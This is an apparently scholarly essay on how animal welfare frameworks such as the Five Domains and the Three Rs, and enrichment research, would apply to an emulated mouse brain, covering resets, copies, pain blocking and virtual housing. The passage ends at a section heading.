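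However carefully a panel reports its reasoning, readers can't tell whether another panel would have agreed. Emulation could help, because a laboratory could give two panels the same complete recording of an emulated mouse's day and compare their grades. But at first those grades would be less well founded than grades for living mice, because no panel would have experience with emulated ones. Until somebody has run such tests, the domains are better suited to planning an emulated mouse's care than to proving to an inspector that she is well.

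### The emulated mouse, domain by domain

The example mouse has a virtual body in a virtual cage, and the operator controls both. Some items on the list apply to her much as they did to the living mouse. Others need a new meaning, and some apply only if a programmer chooses to model them.

| Domain | Carries over | Changes meaning | No counterpart unless modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Hunger, thirst, pleasure in eating | Food and water | Malnutrition, dehydration |
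| Physical environment | Warmth, light, noise and smell as she senses them | Space | Foul air, damp bedding |
| Health | Pain, nausea, weakness | Illness, treatment | Infection, loss of muscle |
| Behavioural interactions | Choice, exploration, company | Human conduct | Handling by a keeper |

#### Nutrition

A living mouse's hunger depends partly on hormones from her stomach and fat tissue, which act on cells at the base of her brain. The emulation includes those brain cells but has no stomach or fat, so a programmer has to supply the hunger signal. If the virtual body has a simulated metabolism, the signal rises between meals and falls when the emulated mouse eats. The usual rule about ready access to food and water then applies almost unchanged.

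Simpler designs are riskier. A laboratory studying vision might leave out metabolism and fix the hunger signal at the value it had during the recordings. If the recorded mouse was hungry, the emulation could be hungry all the time, and eating would not help. Mellor and colleagues think that unpleasant feelings an animal can't relieve may do more damage than sharp but brief ones, so the emulation's hunger could be worse than any the mouse felt between meals in her cage.

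The programmer could also fix the signal at "full". McCulloch's objection that an animal without hunger would starve doesn't apply, because a virtual body doesn't have to lose weight. But the mouse would probably also lose much of the pleasure of eating. The Five Domains give no guidance on whether an operator may remove a need instead of meeting it.

Assessors would also lack some of the evidence they rely on. Littlewood and colleagues mention two signs of thirst: the animal searches for water, and its skin is slow to spring back after a pinch. An emulated mouse could search for water, but her skin would not dry out unless somebody had modelled that.

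#### Physical environment

Mellor and colleagues call bad housing conditions "unavoidable" because the animal can't get away from them. This is also true of a virtual cage, where every condition is a setting that only the operator can change. Many of the usual nuisances are absent by default. For example, soiled bedding gives off no ammonia unless a programmer adds the smell. Omissions are the more likely problem, since a bare virtual cage may have no warm nest, no scent of other mice and nothing to touch but a flat floor.

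A minimum floor area means something different for an emulated mouse. For living mice, it is a compromise between what suits the animals and what laboratories can afford, but an operator can enlarge a virtual cage tenfold by changing a number. Bedding that the mouse can shred and dig in takes far more computing power. A code that copied the 330 square centimetre minimum would therefore regulate floor area, which is easy to provide, and leave out the more demanding bedding.

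The physical environment of the server running the emulation is not the mouse's environment. An overheating server will make her feel hot only if somebody has connected a thermometer to her modelled skin. Overheating can still harm her by corrupting data or cutting the run short, and those risks belong under health.

#### Health

In an emulated mouse, software faults take the place of infections and tumours. If a mistake doubled the strength of the synapses that carry pain signals from her feet, the mouse might be in pain at every step, even though an inspector examining the virtual body would find no wound. Corrupted data could have a similar effect, and an error in the synapses that restrain activity could cause seizures. The Five Domains model can treat all of these faults as illnesses, because in that model a disease matters for the feelings it causes.

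The provision for prevention, or rapid diagnosis and treatment, still works. Prevention would mean testing the model before a long run and checking stored files for errors. Researchers could diagnose faults by comparing the emulation's neural activity with recordings from the original mouse, which is more than a vet can usually do. A fault present from the start would be harder to diagnose because the emulation would have no healthy period for comparison. Some of the recordings would come from a mouse under experimental conditions, so a match would not prove that the emulated mouse was comfortable.

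Treatment changes the most. An operator could cure a fault by restoring a copy saved the day before, but the mouse would lose everything she had learned since. If the fault was in the original model, a programmer would have to alter the mouse's brain, which might change her behaviour in other ways. A code would have to state which of these counts as treatment and who must agree to it.

#### Behavioural interactions

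This domain depends on agency, an animal's ability to act on its own goals. Littlewood and colleagues argue that choices matter to an animal only if they lead to different outcomes and are neither trivially easy nor impossibly hard. A virtual cage can easily fail the first condition. It might show the mouse a tunnel she can't enter because it is only a picture on the wall, or sawdust that stays flat however long she digs.

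Her body can fail the condition as well. If it had pre-trained controllers like those of Eon's virtual fly, she might try to back away from something and find herself walking smoothly forward. An observer would see normal behaviour and might give her a good grade, although she had lost control of her legs. Company can be assessed much as it is for a living mouse if somebody supplies a companion, but human conduct can't. When a keeper picks up a living mouse, an assessor can watch whether the mouse struggles, freezes or comes back to be handled again. The 2020 paper suggests grading friendly contact by its frequency, variety, duration and form, with a total of zero if any of the four is missing. The emulated mouse would normally score zero because nobody touches her, though this may not harm her if she doesn't miss people. But the people who run her have more power over her than any keeper.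 They can move her to another cage instantly, make her afraid by stimulating a few neurons or stop her altogether. She can't see them do it, so she can't learn to trust or avoid them. Her behaviour therefore gives an assessor little evidence about how they treat her, and inspectors would have to look at a log of the operator's commands.

The provisions updated in 2026 help in part. One covers "predictable human interactions the animal can influence or avoid". An emulated mouse could have such interactions only if the software gave her a way to refuse, such as a shelter where no experiment could start. Another provision, called integrated care, requires everyone who deals with the animal to look after her consistently over time. For an emulation, that could mean keeping her settings the same when another researcher takes over the project.

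#### Mental state

Littlewood and colleagues divide inferring an animal's feelings into two steps. The assessor works out what a sign indicates about the animal's condition, then names the feeling that condition probably causes. For example, a low body weight suggests that an animal isn't getting enough food, so the assessor infers hunger.

An emulated mouse's physical condition is easier to measure than a living mouse's, but it is harder to infer her feelings from it. The operator can look up exactly what she has eaten, how far she has walked and which neurons have fired. But inferring feelings from this information relies on biology that a living mouse has in full and an emulation may have only in part. If a programmer gave her a thin body but set her hunger signal to "full", her weight is not evidence of hunger. The assessor therefore has to confirm that each part of the virtual body sends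 signals to the brain. Even then, the conclusion that she feels hungry depends on her being sentient.

Resetting creates a problem for the grades, which depend partly on duration. An operator could frighten the mouse for one minute, restore her to how she was before, and repeat this a thousand times. She would never remember more than one minute of fear. Each run might rate a B, or "tolerably low", but the total is more than sixteen hours. The Five Domains don't specify whether to grade each run or the total. Grading the total is safer, since a laboratory could otherwise get a low grade for almost any experiment by splitting it into short runs.

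### Positive welfare

Welfare scientists increasingly think that avoiding suffering is not enough. The Farm Animal Welfare Council introduced the idea of "a life worth living" and the higher standard of "a good life". Littlewood and colleagues define a good life as one in which positive experiences predominate, and they make this the overall aim of care.

Emulation strengthens the case for including positive welfare in a code. On a farm, an animal with no hunger, pain or fear usually has food, shelter and some company, because farmers use these to prevent the problems. The operator of an emulation could instead silence the neurons responsible and leave the mouse in an empty space. The mouse might then have every freedom *from* something but nothing to do. McCulloch's argument that the five freedoms together amount to good welfare would still hold in this case, but only because one of them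 is a freedom to express normal behaviour. Under the Five Domains, the same mouse might receive an A for the absence of suffering but a 0 for enjoyment, which would show that it lacked positive welfare.

To get a plus, the mouse must have opportunities to do things she finds rewarding and must use them. An assessor then cautiously judges how much she enjoys them. The opportunities and their use are simple to check in software, which can record every visit to a nest. But the evidence that choice improves welfare is still limited. Littlewood and colleagues cite a review in which most experiments found that animals did better when they could choose, but the experiments were few and covered a narrow range of species.

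With both scales, a laboratory might also try to make up for pain with pleasure. An operator might stimulate reward circuits after every painful test and report that the mouse's experiences were good on balance. Hampton and colleagues note that another assessment system, Welfare Quality, has rules to stop high values on some measures from compensating for low values on others. A code for emulations would need a similar rule because artificial pleasure would be easy to add.

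### Tait's Five Freedoms of AI Welfare

*Lions and Tigers and AI, Oh My* (Tait, 2024) has already adapted the Five Freedoms to software, in a version meant for any conscious AI. Its freedoms are from discomfort and harm; constraints on inherent functions; fear and distress; malfunction and systemic degradation; and resource deprivation. Tait chose the Five Freedoms because they are written in plain language and already familiar to lawmakers and campaigners in many countries.

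Tait's argument for protection is that a conscious system has sensations and a point of view, so it can feel pleasure and pain and therefore deserves moral consideration. The step from sensations to pleasure and pain is doubtful, since a system might have experiences that felt neither good nor bad. Tait concedes that nobody knows whether a conscious AI could feel pleasure or pain. This doubt matters less for an emulated mouse, because if she is conscious, the most likely reason is that the model reproduces a mouse's brain, including the parts involved in pain.

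Tait sets out each freedom in logical notation. In one formula, V⁻ = f(Q, x), bad feeling (V⁻) is a function of an experience (Q) and a harmful condition (x), such as discomfort. Tait says little about the function except that more of the condition makes the experience worse. The formula therefore states the claim compactly but adds no reason to believe it.

Some of the translations fit the mouse badly. Tait replaces food and water with electricity, computing power, data and network access. But a mouse emulation that gets half the computing power it needs will usually just run more slowly. Its modelled hunger cells receive the same signals in the same order, so the shortage should not make it hungry. Tait looked for a machine's equivalent of food, but the older wording is better here because it is about the feeling of hunger, which the emulation may have inherited directly. Tait also counts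 stress on a server as discomfort for the AI that runs on it, which would be true of the mouse only if the mouse could sense the server.

The freedom from malfunction is more useful, because it covers software faults that the original list of injury and disease leaves out. Tait adds that a malfunctioning system is more likely to come to further harm. Tait also helpfully connects fear with the perception that one can't control or predict one's surroundings. An emulated mouse could have good reason to perceive its surroundings that way, because an operator can remove its companion without warning, whereas a living mouse usually gets some warning when the cage lid opens.

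The freedom from constraints on inherent functions needs a clearer definition before anyone applies it to the emulated mouse. Tait includes functions that a designer has given a system, such as managing traffic. For the mouse, the term could mean digging and nest-building, which her brain is organised to do. But a laboratory could claim that it built her for experiments, so experimenting on her respects her function. A code should explicitly rule out this second reading.

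Tait tests the framework on three imaginary systems: a hospital monitor, a traffic controller and a personal assistant. Each system wants to do the job its owner wants done, so looking after it means maintaining it, supplying it with data and letting it work. Tait says the traffic controller would need little more than an unconscious system does, apart from help when it became distressed. Laboratory animals are a harder test because an experiment may require the fear or pain that the code is meant to prevent. Tait accepts that people could still own and use conscious AI, as they do animals, and expects practices such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) to continue in a changed form. But the framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of an experiment against the harm to its subject, which is what a laboratory running an emulated mouse would most often need.

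### How far the codes stretch

Animal welfare scientists have already found these codes limited when applied to insects and other animals very unlike humans. *Near and Dear?* (Arndt, van der Staay and Goerlich, 2024) points out that current ideas of welfare presuppose sentience, which most animal species may lack. The paper defines an animal as a multicellular organism that moves, feeds and senses, so its proposals don't cover emulations, but emulations raise a similar difficulty.

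When nobody has studied a species closely, scientists often reason from its relatives. If there is good evidence that one species feels pain, a close relative that inherited the same traits probably does too. This reasoning is harder to apply to an emulated mouse. Her wiring would be closer to the original mouse's than any other mouse's is, but it would be copied rather than inherited, and she would be made of different material from every animal the argument has been used for. The comparison supports using a mouse's needs as the starting point for her care, but it can't show that the change of material makes no difference.

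Arndt and colleagues consider four ways to guide the treatment of animals that may not be sentient. One is to write separate concepts for different groups, which they reject because each concept would start its own dispute about criteria. A separate code for emulations would have the same drawback, but one may be unavoidable because emulations can be paused, reset and edited.

Another approach is to define welfare without mentioning feelings. The biologist Marian Dawkins proposes that an animal is doing well if it is healthy and has what it wants. Arndt and colleagues doubt that this works for very simple animals, which may not want anything in the relevant sense, and they think it leaves out how the animal experiences its life. The definition is more useful for a mouse emulation. Researchers could observe what she works for and what she avoids, and use this to decide what to put in her cage,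 without first settling whether she is conscious. They would still not know whether any of it mattered to her.

Arndt and colleagues prefer the concept of animal integrity for species that are not sentient, and as an addition to welfare for those that are. They use an earlier definition, which covers an animal's wholeness, the balance typical of its species and its ability to sustain itself in a suitable environment. An animal can lose its integrity without noticing, so the concept would give a reason to object if an operator deleted the mouse's hunger or fear, even if she felt better afterwards. However, it is too strict as a general standard for emulations, because even the best-kept emulated mouse would fail it. Every emulation leaves out some of the original's biology, and none can sustain itself without a computer and somebody to run it.

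The remaining option is precaution, which means protecting a species while its sentience is uncertain. Arndt and colleagues would limit this to cases where there are reasonable grounds to suspect sentience, and they want research to replace precaution as quickly as possible. For insects, further work on nerves and behaviour may gradually reduce the doubt. The doubt about an emulated mouse is partly about whether a computer can feel anything, and mouse-like behaviour will not settle that. Legislators who extend the Five Domains to emulations as a precaution should therefore expect the rules to last for decades and write them in enough detail for laboratories to follow.

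## The Three Rs when the research subject can be copied

The Five Domains can help a laboratory plan an emulated mouse's care, but not decide whether a painful experiment on her should go ahead. For living animals, regulators decide this with the Three Rs (replacement, reduction and refinement) and a harm-benefit assessment. William Russell and Rex Burch set out the Three Rs in a 1959 book, when every research subject was a separate animal that could not be restored after death.

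### The rules for living animals

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) makes the Three Rs binding. Replacement means using a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible. Reduction means using as few animals as the project's aims allow. Refinement means changing housing, care and procedures so they cause as little pain, distress and lasting harm as possible. The rules cover any scientific use that may hurt an animal at least as much as a skilfully inserted needle.

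A project that satisfies the Three Rs can still fail the harm-benefit assessment. Under Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, the government must weigh the animals' suffering, pain and distress against the expected benefit to people, animals or the environment before it grants a project licence. Officials also class each procedure as mild, moderate, severe or "non-recovery" (the animal never wakes from the anaesthetic). In *Advancing the 3Rs*, Grimm, Biller-Andorno and colleagues describe the Three Rs and this assessment as the link between the intrinsic value of animals and the value of scientific knowledge, which are otherwise in tension.

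In 2018 Bostrom suggested that something like the Three Rs should perhaps guide research on some digital creatures. He left the details to others and warned that rules suited to animals might not suit digital minds. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) also draws on the Three Rs, but would let organisations develop conscious AI only if doing so contributed significantly to aims such as protecting future AI systems that matter morally. If that rule applied to emulations, a laboratory could not justify creating a sentient emulated mouse by citing the epilepsy drugs it hoped to test on her, although those drugs would count as a benefit in a British licence assessment.

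### Replacement

Grimm and colleagues list computer modelling among the methods that replace animals, and an emulated mouse easily fits the directive's wording because she is not a live animal. If European law recognised an emulation as a way to do a particular test, laboratories could no longer use living mice for it, yet nothing would limit what they did to emulated ones. Morally, the emulation is a replacement only if she has no interests of her own, because otherwise the laboratory has exchanged one subject for another.

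Replacing living mice with emulations may still be worthwhile. Scientists are much more confident that living mice are sentient than that emulations are, so moving a painful experiment to an emulation lowers the expected suffering if the number of subjects stays the same. But that number will probably rise, and enough extra runs would cancel the gain from sparing one living mouse. The comparison should also include the mice whose brains the laboratory records and maps, and any living mice it uses to check the model.

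Laboratories could also apply replacement to emulations by using the least complete model sufficient to answer the question. A model of the visual cortex may be enough to see how a drug changes activity there. Nobody can be certain that a partial model feels nothing, but a piece of cortex is less likely to suffer than an emulation of a whole mouse with working pain pathways. The directive has a similar rule for living animals, under which researchers should prefer those with the lowest capacity to suffer.

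### Reduction

Cost limits the number of living mice in a study because somebody has to breed, house and feed each one, whereas running an emulation again takes only computing time.

*The 3Rs alone will not reduce total animal experimentation numbers* (2023) argues that reduction has never controlled the total number of animals used. It applies to the number within each study, so the total can rise while every study complies. Genetically modified animals, for example, greatly increased the number of animals in research worldwide. Swiss authorities promoted the Three Rs as a way to bring the total down. When it rose, the government replied that the average experiment was using fewer animals. The organisation that commissioned Russell and Burch's book aimed more broadly to reduce "the sum total of pain and fear" that people inflict on animals. That aim suits emulations better. A regulator could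 give each laboratory a yearly allowance of hours at each level of severity, in addition to approving individual studies.

If the program involves no chance and the emulated mouse and her cage start in the same state, a second run will give the same result as the first, so the principle of reduction already rules it out. Runs with different doses or different random noise provide new information, but only about that one mouse, however many there are. To learn how other mice would respond, the laboratory would have to emulate more animals.

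Copies are most useful for comparisons. Two copies of one saved state would start out identical, so a researcher could give a drug to one, withhold it from the other and attribute any difference to the drug. Laboratories already use animals bred for research partly because their known background reduces variation, which means a study needs fewer of them.

### Counting copies

If a scheduling error makes a laboratory run an emulation's painful hour a thousand times, it is unclear whether the laboratory has caused a thousand hours of pain or one. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) considers a similar puzzle about good lives. He imagines Alice, who is terminally ill at 21. Researchers scan her brain just before she dies. They can then run the rest of her life many times, identically and cut off from the outside world, or run the lives of the same number of different people once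 each. If every life has equal value and values add up, the two choices are equally good.

Kent finds this hard to accept. He distinguishes "replication inferiority", the view that the repeats are worth less than the lives of different people, from "replication futility", the stronger view that they add nothing. Some of his reasons are that a universe with a billion Alices seems less interesting than one with a billion different people, and that giving all the lives to Alice seems unfair. These reasons apply only to good lives, because a painful hour hurts no less when it is a repeat.

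If experience depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing may not matter, and a thousand identical runs might produce a single experience of pain. Kent points out that it is hard to say what counts as one run, since someone could imagine dividing every wire in a computer and call the result several computers. The view that identical runs share one experience is awkward for anyone who wants to protect emulations, because it comes from functionalism, which is also the main reason to think that an emulated mouse could be sentient.

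A code should count every run, even though identical runs may amount to only one experience. If each run is a separate experience, counting a thousand painful hour-long runs as one would ignore 999 hours of pain. Counting them all would hardly hinder research, because identical runs provide no new information.

Nearly identical runs are a bigger practical problem than exact repeats, since laboratories would have good reasons to do them. Kent argues that if exact repeats add no value, repeats with tiny differences, such as a brief change in the shade of a colour, can add very little. A laboratory could use this argument to count ten thousand slightly varied experiments on an emulated mouse as roughly one animal. The simplest safeguard is to count each run that somebody starts, although some cases would be unclear, such as a data centre that computes one run on two machines to catch errors.

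### Refinement

The directive generally requires anaesthesia and pain relief. In a living mouse, a drug that dulls pain may also slow her breathing or make her drowsy. In an emulation, an operator could silence particular pain neurons just before an incision and switch them back on afterwards, leaving everything else alone. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might leave pain systems out of the model, but permanently removing a capacity raises separate questions.

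Blocking pain can spoil an experiment even if the block affects nothing else. Pain changes how a mouse sleeps, eats, moves and learns, so an emulation of an arthritic mouse that felt no pain would be a poor guide to arthritis. A study of vision would probably be unaffected. European law already allows researchers to withhold anaesthesia if it is incompatible with the purpose of the procedure, though not for serious injuries that may cause severe pain. With an emulation, researchers could test whether the pain was necessary by running the experiment once with the block and once without. If the results matched, every later run should use the block, which could prevent thousands of painful runs.

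Blocking an emulated mouse's pain might also stop it squealing without ending its suffering, since nobody knows exactly which activity in a mouse's brain makes pain unpleasant. The European Union's directive on animal research prohibits drugs that stop an animal showing pain unless it also has adequate anaesthesia or pain relief. A code for emulations needs the same rule for software that suppresses squealing or flinching. It should also keep protecting emulated animals whose pain has been blocked, as the directive does for living animals given successful pain relief, because the block could fail.

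Researchers also refine experiments by setting humane endpoints, which are signs that an experiment must stop. A technician can check a living mouse only so often, whereas a program could check an emulated one every second and pause the run automatically. Britain may soon standardise such limits. NC3Rs' *Rethinking the project licence application and assessment process to maximise 3Rs impacts* (2026), a review that the Home Office commissioned from the national centre for the Three Rs, recommends a library of pre-approved procedures that applicants could use but not edit. People consulted for the review thought up to 80% of the steps in experiments were common enough to standardise. For an emulation, the approved procedure could be the program itself, including its time limit and pain block.

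Other refinements will come only from studying how the mouse reacts. Laboratory staff usually picked mice up by the tail until experiments showed that this made the mice more anxious than being carried in a tunnel or cupped hands. An emulated mouse might find a sudden change of virtual cage just as unpleasant, and researchers would have to test whether it does.

### Pausing, deleting and restoring

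At the end of a procedure, European law requires a laboratory to kill an animal that is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain. If an emulated mouse was in pain, the laboratory could instead pause her while it looked for the fault. Pausing the program stops every modelled neuron, so she would presumably feel nothing, and she would not notice the gap when the program resumed. But if nobody ever restarted her, she would be effectively dead, even though nobody had decided to kill her. The same law protects an animal until somebody kills it, rehomes it or returns it to a suitable habitat. A code could similarly require the laboratory to keep a paused mouse on its register until somebody resumed or deleted her.

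Deletion could easily meet the standard for humane killing, which is minimum pain, suffering and distress. The laboratory can stop the program instantly, without catching or injecting the mouse. How much the mouse loses depends on what the laboratory has saved. Sandberg says that death is bad partly because it irreversibly ends experience and identity, and he uses the term "partial death" for an emulation that loses only the time since its last backup. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a summary of his 2014 paper, lists killing one version while others keep running as an open question.

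The law already allows laboratories to kill mice painlessly, so a ban on deleting emulated mice would be hard to justify. A code could treat deleting one run as a minor loss if a recent copy survived, and deleting the last copy as a killing that a named person had to approve.

Restoring a mouse from a saved state is closer to reusing an animal in another experiment. The directive normally allows reuse only if the earlier procedures were mild or moderate, the animal has fully recovered and the next procedure will not be severe. A vet must also consider the animal's experience over its lifetime. These conditions assume that a mouse carries the effects of one experiment into the next, but a restored mouse would always seem fully recovered, and her lifetime experience would contain no trace of what had happened since the save. A laboratory could therefore put her through severe procedures repeatedly,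 restoring her after each one and presenting her as unused.

The limits on reuse should therefore apply to the saved state and all the runs that start from it. European laboratories already keep an individual history file for every dog, cat and primate, though not for every mouse. A similar file for each saved state could list every run, its severity and how it ended.

An operator might instead keep the mouse running and erase only her memory of the procedure. This could spare her months of fear, so it may be a refinement, but she would still have felt the pain. The directive bases its severity reports on what the animal actually experienced, and reports on emulations should do the same. Deleting the mouse at the end of a run would not make the procedure "non-recovery" unless she had been unconscious throughout.

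### An upper limit to suffering

The Three Rs and the harm-benefit assessment allow an experiment that causes terrible suffering if no milder method would work and the expected benefit is large enough. In *From Unpleasant to Unbearable*, Olsson, Nicol and colleagues argue for an absolute limit on suffering. Denmark adopted one in 1993, after one of them, Peter Sandøe, drafted a report for the country's Animal Ethics Council. Danish regulators have since refused poisoning tests that end in death and experiments that induce learned helplessness, in which an animal stops trying to escape.

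The European version prohibits severe suffering that is likely to last and can't be relieved. Member states can make exceptions for scientific reasons but must report them, and by July 2019 none had reported any. Olsson and colleagues are only cautiously encouraged by this, because several hundred review bodies decide for themselves what counts as severe.

Olsson and colleagues mainly argue that severe suffering differs in kind from milder suffering. It takes over an animal's attention and prevents normal life, and the animal may never fully recover even if its situation improves. They also argue that if scientists are allowed to cause such suffering, many will find a reason why their own experiment qualifies, whereas a ban would probably lead them to find another method. Drug regulators found another method during the AIDS crisis, when they began to approve drugs based on blood tests without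 waiting to see whether patients lived longer. Olsson and colleagues think that similar early measures, together with better supportive care, could replace most severe animal experiments. They accept that some hard cases may remain, and may differ slightly among themselves about whether to allow exceptions.

If legislators copied the European limit word for word, it would prohibit nothing that a laboratory might do to an emulated mouse, because an operator could always end her suffering by pausing the program. Failure to recover would no longer be a useful sign either, since a reset would return her to health. The limit would have to apply to each run as the mouse experiences it. Reviewers could ask whether the suffering would crowd out everything else she experiences, and whether it would do lasting damage if the run continued without a reset. They would have little to measure, because very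 intense pain disrupts the memory and learning that many welfare tests depend on. Olsson and colleagues therefore recommend assuming that situations known to cause severe suffering in people also cause it in similarly complex animals, unless the suffering depends on mental abilities the animals lack.

The case for a limit is in some ways stronger for emulations. A living mouse in extreme distress may collapse or die, but an operator can keep a virtual body alive and stimulate its pain neurons for as long as the computer runs. A harm-benefit assessment would also be easier to manipulate for an emulation. An absolute limit would prevent the laboratory from justifying extreme distress by arguing that the mouse probably isn't sentient, that she will remember nothing, or that the results could help millions of patients.

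The main drawback of an upper limit on severity is that it would rule out the experiments in which using an emulation could spare living animals the most suffering. The United States has no such limit for laboratory animals, so a limit there that covered only emulations could lead researchers to return to living mice, which are much more likely to suffer than emulations are. It would be better to adopt one limit for both.

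## Environmental enrichment and standards for virtual environments

Refinement applies to housing as well as experiments, and laboratory mice spend most of their lives in their cages. The usual way to improve a cage is environmental enrichment, which means changing it so that the animal can do things it is motivated to do. A code would have to specify much more for an emulated mouse, because its virtual cage contains only what a programmer has written. Research on living animals offers some guidance, because it shows how poor housing affects them and what they will work to get.

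### Stereotypic behaviour and its causes

In 1994 a polar bear named Gus spent much of his time swimming figures of eight in his pool at New York's Central Park Zoo, according to Scientific American's *Zoo Life Problematic for Peripatetic Carnivores*. This is stereotypic behaviour, meaning repetitive, unvarying movement with no apparent function. Caged mice repeatedly chew the bars, flip backwards off the wall or run the same route along the cage lid. Mason and Latham (2004), in *Can't stop, won't stop*, estimated that more than 85 million farm, laboratory and zoo animals worldwide showed stereotypic behaviour.

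One explanation for stereotypic behaviour, given by Würbel (2007) in *Environmental Enrichment does not Disrupt Standardisation of Animal Experiments*, is frustration from repeated failed attempts to reach something the animal values, such as shelter, or to do something it is strongly motivated to do. Bar-chewing, for example, may begin as an attempt to escape. Another explanation is that a young mouse in barren housing, with little to explore or handle, gets too little stimulation for normal brain development and may grow up less able to stop repeating an action.

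Novak, Bailoo and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Cage-Induced Stereotypies on Measures of Affective State and Recurrent Perseveration*, looked for this inability in two strains of mice. Each mouse chose 80 times between two compartments, one of which held a chocolate pellet, and a computer program made the pellet's position unpredictable. In one strain, the mice that ran fixed routes most often also repeated their choices most, but bar-chewing was not linked to repeated choices. In the other strain, neither movement was. Frustration and altered brain function may both cause these movements, and the importance of each may depend on the strain and the movement.

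If an emulated mouse runs in circles because she is frustrated, a better virtual cage should help. But if barren housing altered the original mouse's brain before anyone recorded it, the emulation would copy the alteration and might run in circles even in an excellent cage. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Stereotyped behaviors* that such behaviour often persists after an animal's conditions improve. Würbel thinks enrichment helps most early in life. A code for emulations should therefore require laboratories to raise mice in enriched housing if they plan to emulate them. The extra cost per run would be small, since a laboratory might run one mouse's emulation thousands of times.

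### An unreliable sign of present welfare

Stereotypic behaviour is better evidence about a cage than about how a particular animal in it feels. Mason and Latham found that about 68% of the situations that cause or increase it also reduce welfare by other measures. But among individuals within a poor environment, about 60% of the accounts they surveyed linked more stereotypic behaviour with better welfare, and about 20% linked it with worse, so an animal that sits quietly in a bad cage could be the one coping worst. Repeating a movement may calm an animal or partly make up for an activity it cannot do. Some movements also become habits and outlast the conditions that caused them.

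Novak and colleagues also got mixed results when they tested the mood of their mice. They taught each mouse that some arms of a maze led to something pleasant and others to something unpleasant, then opened new arms in between. In one strain, mice that did back-flips tended to avoid these ambiguous arms, as a pessimistic animal might, but bar-chewers did not. In the other strain, neither bar-chewing nor route-running was linked to pessimism.

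Mason and Latham conclude that people should take stereotypic behaviour seriously as a warning of possible suffering but never use it as the only measure of welfare. They also advise reducing it only by addressing the motivation behind it. The absence of stereotypic behaviour would be even less informative in an emulated mouse. If her virtual body had trained controllers only for walking and grooming, she could not chew bars or do a back-flip however frustrated she was.

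### Why a bigger cage may not help

An operator might respond to an emulated mouse's pacing by enlarging her cage, and research on zoo carnivores once seemed to support this. In a 2003 study of 35 species, Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason found that carnivores with large home ranges in the wild paced more in captivity and lost more of their infants. Scientific American reported that a typical polar bear enclosure is about a millionth the size of the animal's smallest natural range.

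Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023) returned to the question in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, using newer data on the pacing of 456 animals from 27 species and the survival of 13,518 young from 42 species. Range size still predicted pacing, but it explained only about 18% of the variation between species, and it no longer predicted deaths among the young. Itinerancy predicted both. Bandeli and colleagues measured itinerancy by comparing the distance an animal travels in a day with the distance around its yearly range. A polar bear covers a tiny part of its range in a day and keeps moving on to new areas, whereas a red fox goes over much the same ground every day. They suggest that itinerant animals in captivity need more novelty, mental challenge and control over their surroundings. Their study compares species, so it can't prove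 that providing these would stop a particular bear from pacing.

Experiments on mice also cast doubt on floor area as the main standard. In *The motivation of group-housed laboratory mice, Mus musculus, for additional space* (Sherwin, 2004), one mouse from each of six groups could work to enter an extra area of 319, 777 or 1,600 square centimetres. The mice kept working as the required effort rose, but they did not distinguish between the three sizes. *The motivation of group-housed laboratory mice to leave an enriched laboratory cage* (Sherwin, 2007) reports that mice housed with companions, nesting material, a running wheel, a shelter and things to chew still worked to enter an empty neighbouring cage, at every level of effort tested. Access to another space seems to matter to mice even when it is empty, and Sherwin suggests that they may have been patrolling or gathering information.

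### What enrichment achieves

Enrichment often reduces stereotypic behaviour but doesn't reliably abolish it. *Scientific approaches to enrichment and stereotypies in zoo animals* (Swaisgood and Shepherdson, 2005) reviewed the zoo literature and found a significant reduction about 53% of the time. It also found serious weaknesses in the studies' methods and reporting, so some apparent failures may have been real improvements that the studies were too small to detect. Mason and Latham argue that an enrichment can also improve an animal's life without immediately changing its habits.

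There is much more evidence from laboratory rodents, and it covers health as well as behaviour. *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents* (Cait et al., 2022) combined 214 studies of 6,495 mice and rats, comparing standard cages with cages that had additions such as wheels, nesting material or objects to explore. Rodents in standard cages had a 48% higher risk of dying at any given time, and their median survival was about 9% shorter. They also fared worse when researchers induced cancer, heart disease, stroke, anxiety or depression.

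Many of the original studies had flaws. Only about a third reported that the people judging the outcomes did not know which housing each animal came from. Cait and colleagues argue that bias from unblinded judging can't explain the results, because the largest published estimate of that bias is about a quarter of the average effect they found on disease. A more important limit for anyone writing a code is that Cait and colleagues could not tell which improvements mattered most. Studies that added only a running wheel found about as much benefit as studies that added several things.

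An emulated mouse's virtual body will not develop a tumour unless somebody programs one, so survival rates would be useless as a measure of her housing. But Cait and colleagues attribute the illnesses of mice in bare cages to chronic stress, which begins in the brain. If they are right, a bare virtual cage could cause an emulated mouse the same stress as a bare real one, without the disease and early death that reveal the stress in real mice.

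Laboratories have often resisted enrichment because they feared it would make their results more variable. Würbel and colleagues tested this in *Laboratory animal welfare* (2004). They housed 432 female mice of three strains in either small, barren cages or large, enriched ones and repeated the experiment nine times across three laboratories. The enriched cages had a shelter, and twice a week the mice received something new, such as straw, a tunnel or a cardboard house. At ten weeks old, all the mice took four standard behavioural tests. Mice from enriched cages explored more and were less anxious, but their results varied no more than those of mice from barren cages, and the laboratories were no more likely to get conflicting results. Cait and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in variability between standard and enriched housing.

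Standardisation is an even weaker argument for bare cages when the animals are emulations, because laboratories could all use the same elaborate virtual cage by sharing a file. Würbel warns that results from any one kind of housing, barren or enriched, may hold only for that housing. He recommends varying the housing systematically, which would also be easier in software.

### Things a mouse can use

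An object enriches a cage only if the animal does something with it. Hobbiesiefken, Urmersbach and colleagues (2023), in *Rating enrichment items by female group-housed laboratory mice*, hung a lattice ball stuffed with paper and millet seed from the cage lid. Mice ate the seed and pulled out the paper, some of which ended up in their nests, and could go on climbing and gnawing the ball. To count as the same enrichment, a virtual ball would have to let an emulated mouse do all of these things.

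Ideas about what a mouse needs have also changed. *Bored at home?* (2022), a systematic review, notes that some housing researchers called enriched 25 years earlier, such as a cage with a cardboard tube, now only meets basic recommendations. A code for emulations that listed particular objects would probably become outdated just as quickly. Török and Bárdos (2026), in *Ethological Constraints and Welfare-Related Bias in Laboratory Mice*, argue that nest building, social contact and manipulating the surroundings are biological needs and should not be treated as optional. On that view, a code should list activities and let laboratories decide how to make them possible.

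### Finding out what a mouse wants

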